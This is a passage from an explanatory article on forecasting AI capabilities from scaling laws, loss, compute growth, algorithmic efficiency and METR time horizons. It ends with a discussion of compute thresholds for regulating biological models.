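Comparisons between models trained on different data are less reliable. Researchers have to measure the models' loss on the same text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by how well they answered questions about conversations at a given loss. The RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code. Even an accurate measurement of loss can therefore mislead if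 the data it is measured on is unlike the task.

Loss also tracks performance more closely when the training data are fresh. Pearce and colleagues note that earlier studies of robots and game-playing agents had found only a weak relation between the two. Those studies trained models on fixed datasets, where some overfitting may slightly help performance while worsening the loss on new data. This problem does not arise when a model sees each example only once. Repetition may have contributed to the decline in ESM-2, but it is unlikely to explain the decline in ProGen3, whose largest model repeated its data far less.

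Finally, forecasters have to test the relation over a wide enough range of losses. In one study, performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend with loss only because the models' losses were too similar. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite evidence that some abilities become predictable only after loss falls below a threshold. Even if the range is wide, the trend could reverse just beyond it. A forecaster who had tested ESM-2 only up to 650 million parameters would have seen fitness predictions improve with size and wrongly expected the 15-billion-parameter model to be better still.

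## What this means for forecasting AI capabilities

To forecast when AI will be able to do a task, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute and data developers will use in that domain, predict the resulting loss with a scaling law, and decide how low the loss must be for a model to do the task. The forecaster can then use the growth rate of compute to estimate when models will reach that loss.

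### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose that compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and that reducible loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$. A model can do the task once its reducible loss has fallen to a share $q$ of today's. The number of years until then is

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\alpha \ln g}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the central values give 4.2 years:

| Assumption | Favorable | Central | Unfavorable | Years if only this assumption changes |
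|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in compute, $g$ | 4.5 times | 3 times | 2 times | 3.1 to 6.7 |
| Loss exponent, $\alpha$ | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| Reducible loss left when the model can do the task, $q$ | 60% | 50% | 40% | 3.1 to 5.6 |

Each range looks tolerable on its own, but together they give anything from 1.9 to 11 years. If the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and a range of about 2.6 to 7.5 years would be roughly as reliable as each separate range. The compute required could be 17 to 2,100 times today's. It is far more uncertain than the date because compute grows exponentially, so even a large difference in the amount required changes the date by only a few years.

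Real forecasts are usually less certain than this. Fits to the same text losses gave exponents from 0.14 to 0.20, depending only on the value of the irreducible constant. The formula also holds only if the curve does not bend and new data do not run out, and few tests outside language have used more than ten times the compute covered by the original fit.

### The forecast for pixel models

Yan and colleagues project that pixel models would reach about 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet with $10^{24}$ FLOP, which they expect to be feasible within five years. This is one of the few forecasts outside language that include a date. They extrapolate accuracy directly from compute, which avoids the uncertain step of predicting performance from loss. They base the date on a 2024 estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year.

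They describe the increase as 10,000-fold, from $10^{20}$ FLOP. That takes 5.7 years if compute grows fivefold a year, and 6.6 years if it grows fourfold. Starting from their largest test run, at $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, reaching the same level takes 4.9 to 5.7 years. "Within five years" is therefore right only with the faster growth rate and the higher starting point.

The date also depends on image resolution. Extending their projections to 80 percent accuracy gives:

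| Resolution | Projected accuracy at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Compute for 80% accuracy | Years from $10^{20}$ FLOP at 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 54.4% | about $3.5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP | 13 |
| 32×32 | 79.0% | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 6.3 |
| 64×64 | 84.9% | $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 5.4 |

An error in the slope would matter less. If accuracy at 64×64 rose 20 percent more slowly than projected beyond the largest compute budget in the fit, the model would need $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would delay it by a little over a year.

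A bigger problem is that the growth rate describes the largest AI models of any kind, and nobody is scaling pixel models at that pace. The compute is already available. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 38 times as much in 2024, and at the price per FLOP implied by Czech and colleagues' estimate for that model, $10^{24}$ FLOP would cost about $600,000. The projected classifier at 64×64 needs only about 500 million images, less than twice the number in the dataset Yan and colleagues used, so data are not the obstacle either. The date therefore depends mainly on whether a company wants to pay for such a model.

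For classification alone, a company has little reason to use pixel prediction, since methods designed for recognition reach comparable accuracy with less than a thousandth of the compute. Pixel prediction could still be attractive because one simple objective covers both recognizing and generating images, with no labels and no separate tokenizer. But Yan and colleagues note that tasks such as object detection often require images more than 224 pixels wide. A 224×224 image has 12 times as many tokens as a 64×64 one, so a general image model could need much more compute than forecast.

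### Looking back at the 2020 projections

The curves that Henighan and colleagues fitted in 2020 are old enough to compare with what happened next. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, their formulas give these compute-optimal models:

| Data | Best model size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 230 billion parameters | 710 billion |
| Images generated from captions | 180 billion parameters | 910 billion |
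| Text | 1.2 trillion parameters | 140 billion |

Only the text formula, which Henighan and colleagues took from Kaplan's work, has been clearly tested. For the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, it recommends a model of about 810 billion parameters, almost 12 times the size of Chinchilla, which beat Gopher. The other two formulas came from a similar method and have similar exponents for model size, so they probably also recommend models that are too large. The video projection also extrapolates far beyond the original dataset of 700,000 clips, since it requires about 250 times as many.

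The projected losses for video and images are much harder to check because developers changed their methods. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers moved from predicting images pixel by pixel to methods that need less compute, such as generating an image in several stages or compressing patches of it into codes. These newer models predict different tokens or learn by diffusion, so their losses cannot be compared with the 2020 curves.

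Even an accurate loss curve could have led to a poor forecast. The 2020 fit for 32×32 images comes within one nat of the irreducible loss at $2 \times 10^{46}$ FLOP. If compute grew 4.5 times a year from GPT-3's level, it would take about 35 years to reach that point. Henighan and colleagues did not claim that useful image generation required such precision, and generators were in wide use within a few years. A forecaster who assumed that usefulness required near-perfect prediction would have been wrong by decades, mainly because of that assumption.

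### How better methods change the date

A scaling law fitted to one training method leaves out the gains from better methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of $e$ each year, the growth factor in the formula for the date becomes $g \times e$. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take 3.5 years, compared with 6.1 years from compute growth alone.

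For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of this gain, which imply that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about three to four a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, and that even ten times is possible. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

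The source of gains in training efficiency matters for forecasts in other domains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

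Methods for filtering web pages are of little use for protein sequences or robot recordings. If gains were divided between models and data in the same way elsewhere, the 3.7-fold gain from better models could carry over to another domain, but improvements in data would have to be found separately. A forecaster who applied the full rate for language to proteins or robots would then be too optimistic.

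Small experiments can also miss gains that appear only in larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts layers make training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Patel and Han likewise think the main value of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible. But they expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. The relative importance of data and model improvements may therefore be quite different at the frontier than at $10^{19}$ FLOP.

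### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that published OpenAI's pre-training losses, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and set common safety standards. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

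Cotra and Denain found that perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year until February 2026, and has fallen at a rate of 14 percent a year since then. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have expected far less progress in 2026.

OpenAI plotted loss against date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead, which would help outsiders separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

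gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and then the delayed research and unused compute took effect at once. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If this is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. That average is roughly 0.05 nats a year, about twice the earlier rate. Pachocki sees more room for acceleration. According to Lorica, he thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

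Some of the change may come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI tested its models only on its own code, so adding more code to the training data could lower this loss more than the loss on ordinary text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports concerns about a tokenizer change between models and the small test set, but doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

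Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length.

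In 2026, by contrast, loss broke from its trend, but that index and another used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, stayed on theirs. To explain the gap, METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Whether or not this hypothesis is correct, forecasts that rely on loss would have missed the acceleration in capability in 2024 and predicted one in 2026 that the indices did not show.

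### Time horizons in different domains

Some forecasters extrapolate what models can do instead of their loss. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that on software and research tasks, the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

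METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with different time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that horizons for all economically valuable tasks will probably range over several orders of magnitude. For example, according to Epoch AI, the best systems in 2025 scored just over 40 percent on simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds.

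A difference in level can delay a capability by years even if the growth rate is the same. Suppose the horizon in some domain is 100 times shorter than in software. Catching up with today's software horizon takes 6.6 doublings, which is almost four years at seven months each and a little over two years at four months each. A forecaster therefore needs at least one good measurement in the new domain, even if the growth rate carries over.

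Good measurements are becoming harder to get. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that by early March METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that the forecast was much too conservative. But the 95 percent interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 15 months of progress even if the horizon doubles every four months.

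Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can do may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

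METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which may explain part of the gap between coding and judgment.

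There is also a gap between benchmark forecasts and results on work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal results from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. If the gap stayed constant, internal results would lag by about five doublings, or roughly 20 months at the faster rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. If so, a benchmark forecast would still be too optimistic after adding a fixed delay.

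### Does broad scaling imply general progress?

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" of 2023 is a well-known attempt to go from a scaling law to general capability. It asks how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's. If a model's reducible loss is $R$ nats per token, a perfect judge reading human text gains on average $R$ nats of evidence per token that the model did not write it. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs about

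$$\frac{\ln 10}{R} \approx \frac{2.3}{R}\ \text{tokens}.$$

Under the Hoffmann formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.24 nats per token, so a perfect judge would need only about 10 tokens to tell its writing from a human's. For a 10,000-token report to pass as human, the reducible loss would have to fall to about 0.0002. A model that can write expert work indistinguishable from a human's could presumably also do that work. The compute needed to reach that loss is an upper limit on what the work requires, since a model might do the job well without imitating people so closely.

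Human judges are less perceptive than a perfect judge, and the compute estimate is extremely sensitive to the size of that gap. If humans need ten times as many tokens as a perfect judge, the model's reducible loss can be ten times as high, which lowers the required compute by a factor of about 3 million with the Hoffmann exponent of 0.15. The approach also relies on text being a good record of the work. A model that imitated natural proteins perfectly would not produce a better drug, and a robot that imitated its demonstrators perfectly would be no better than they are.

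Another argument for general progress is that the same models tend to do well on many different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, without assuming how capability depends on time or compute. This is useful for forecasting because a model's results on some benchmarks help predict its results on others. But the scale covers models that can be tested on shared benchmarks, and most of these are language models, so it doesn't show whether a separately trained protein or driving model will improve at the same rate.

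Forecasters who treat each domain separately can find support in the evidence above. Pixel models need far more tokens per parameter than text models, protein models can get worse at predicting mutations as their loss falls, and collecting robot data takes people's time. Progress could still be rapid, but a forecaster has to estimate each step again for a new domain.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a general language model can do the task. If it can, as in much programming and office work, then improving one model improves performance on many tasks at once, and broad trends are a reasonable starting point for forecasts. If the task needs a specialized model with its own data, a trend in language models mainly helps predict how much money, computing hardware and engineering skill will be available. Language models could also speed up progress in specialized fields by doing research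 in them, but a scaling law for protein or robot data would not include that effect.

### Compute thresholds for biological models

Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny, and one rule set a separate threshold for biology. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, but sets no separate threshold for biological data.

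The case for a lower threshold is that biological models are small. The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model used about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and ESM3, a much larger protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, used about $10^{24}$. A threshold suited to language models would exclude both, regardless of their capabilities.

A low threshold can still select the wrong models, because larger protein models are often worse at predicting the effects of mutations. But this decline does not occur for viral proteins, and viruses are a major biosecurity concern, so regulators should not take the decline as evidence that large protein models are safe.

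Better methods also weaken any fixed compute threshold. If biological models became three times as efficient each year, the rate often estimated for language models, then by October 2026 about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP would achieve what took $10^{23}$ when Biden signed the order. The order's wording also leaves a gap, because if a general model were trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of it on protein sequences, that tenth would be ten times the biological threshold, yet the model would not be "primarily" a biological one.

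Limits on loss would not solve this problem. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits that include pre-training loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that a company could keep improving its models with reinforcement learning. Loss on text or code also gives no information about a specialized protein model, and low loss on proteins does not reliably indicate what the model can do. Regulators could use a compute threshold to decide which biological models to examine, but they would have to test for dangerous capabilities directly, including in models below the threshold.
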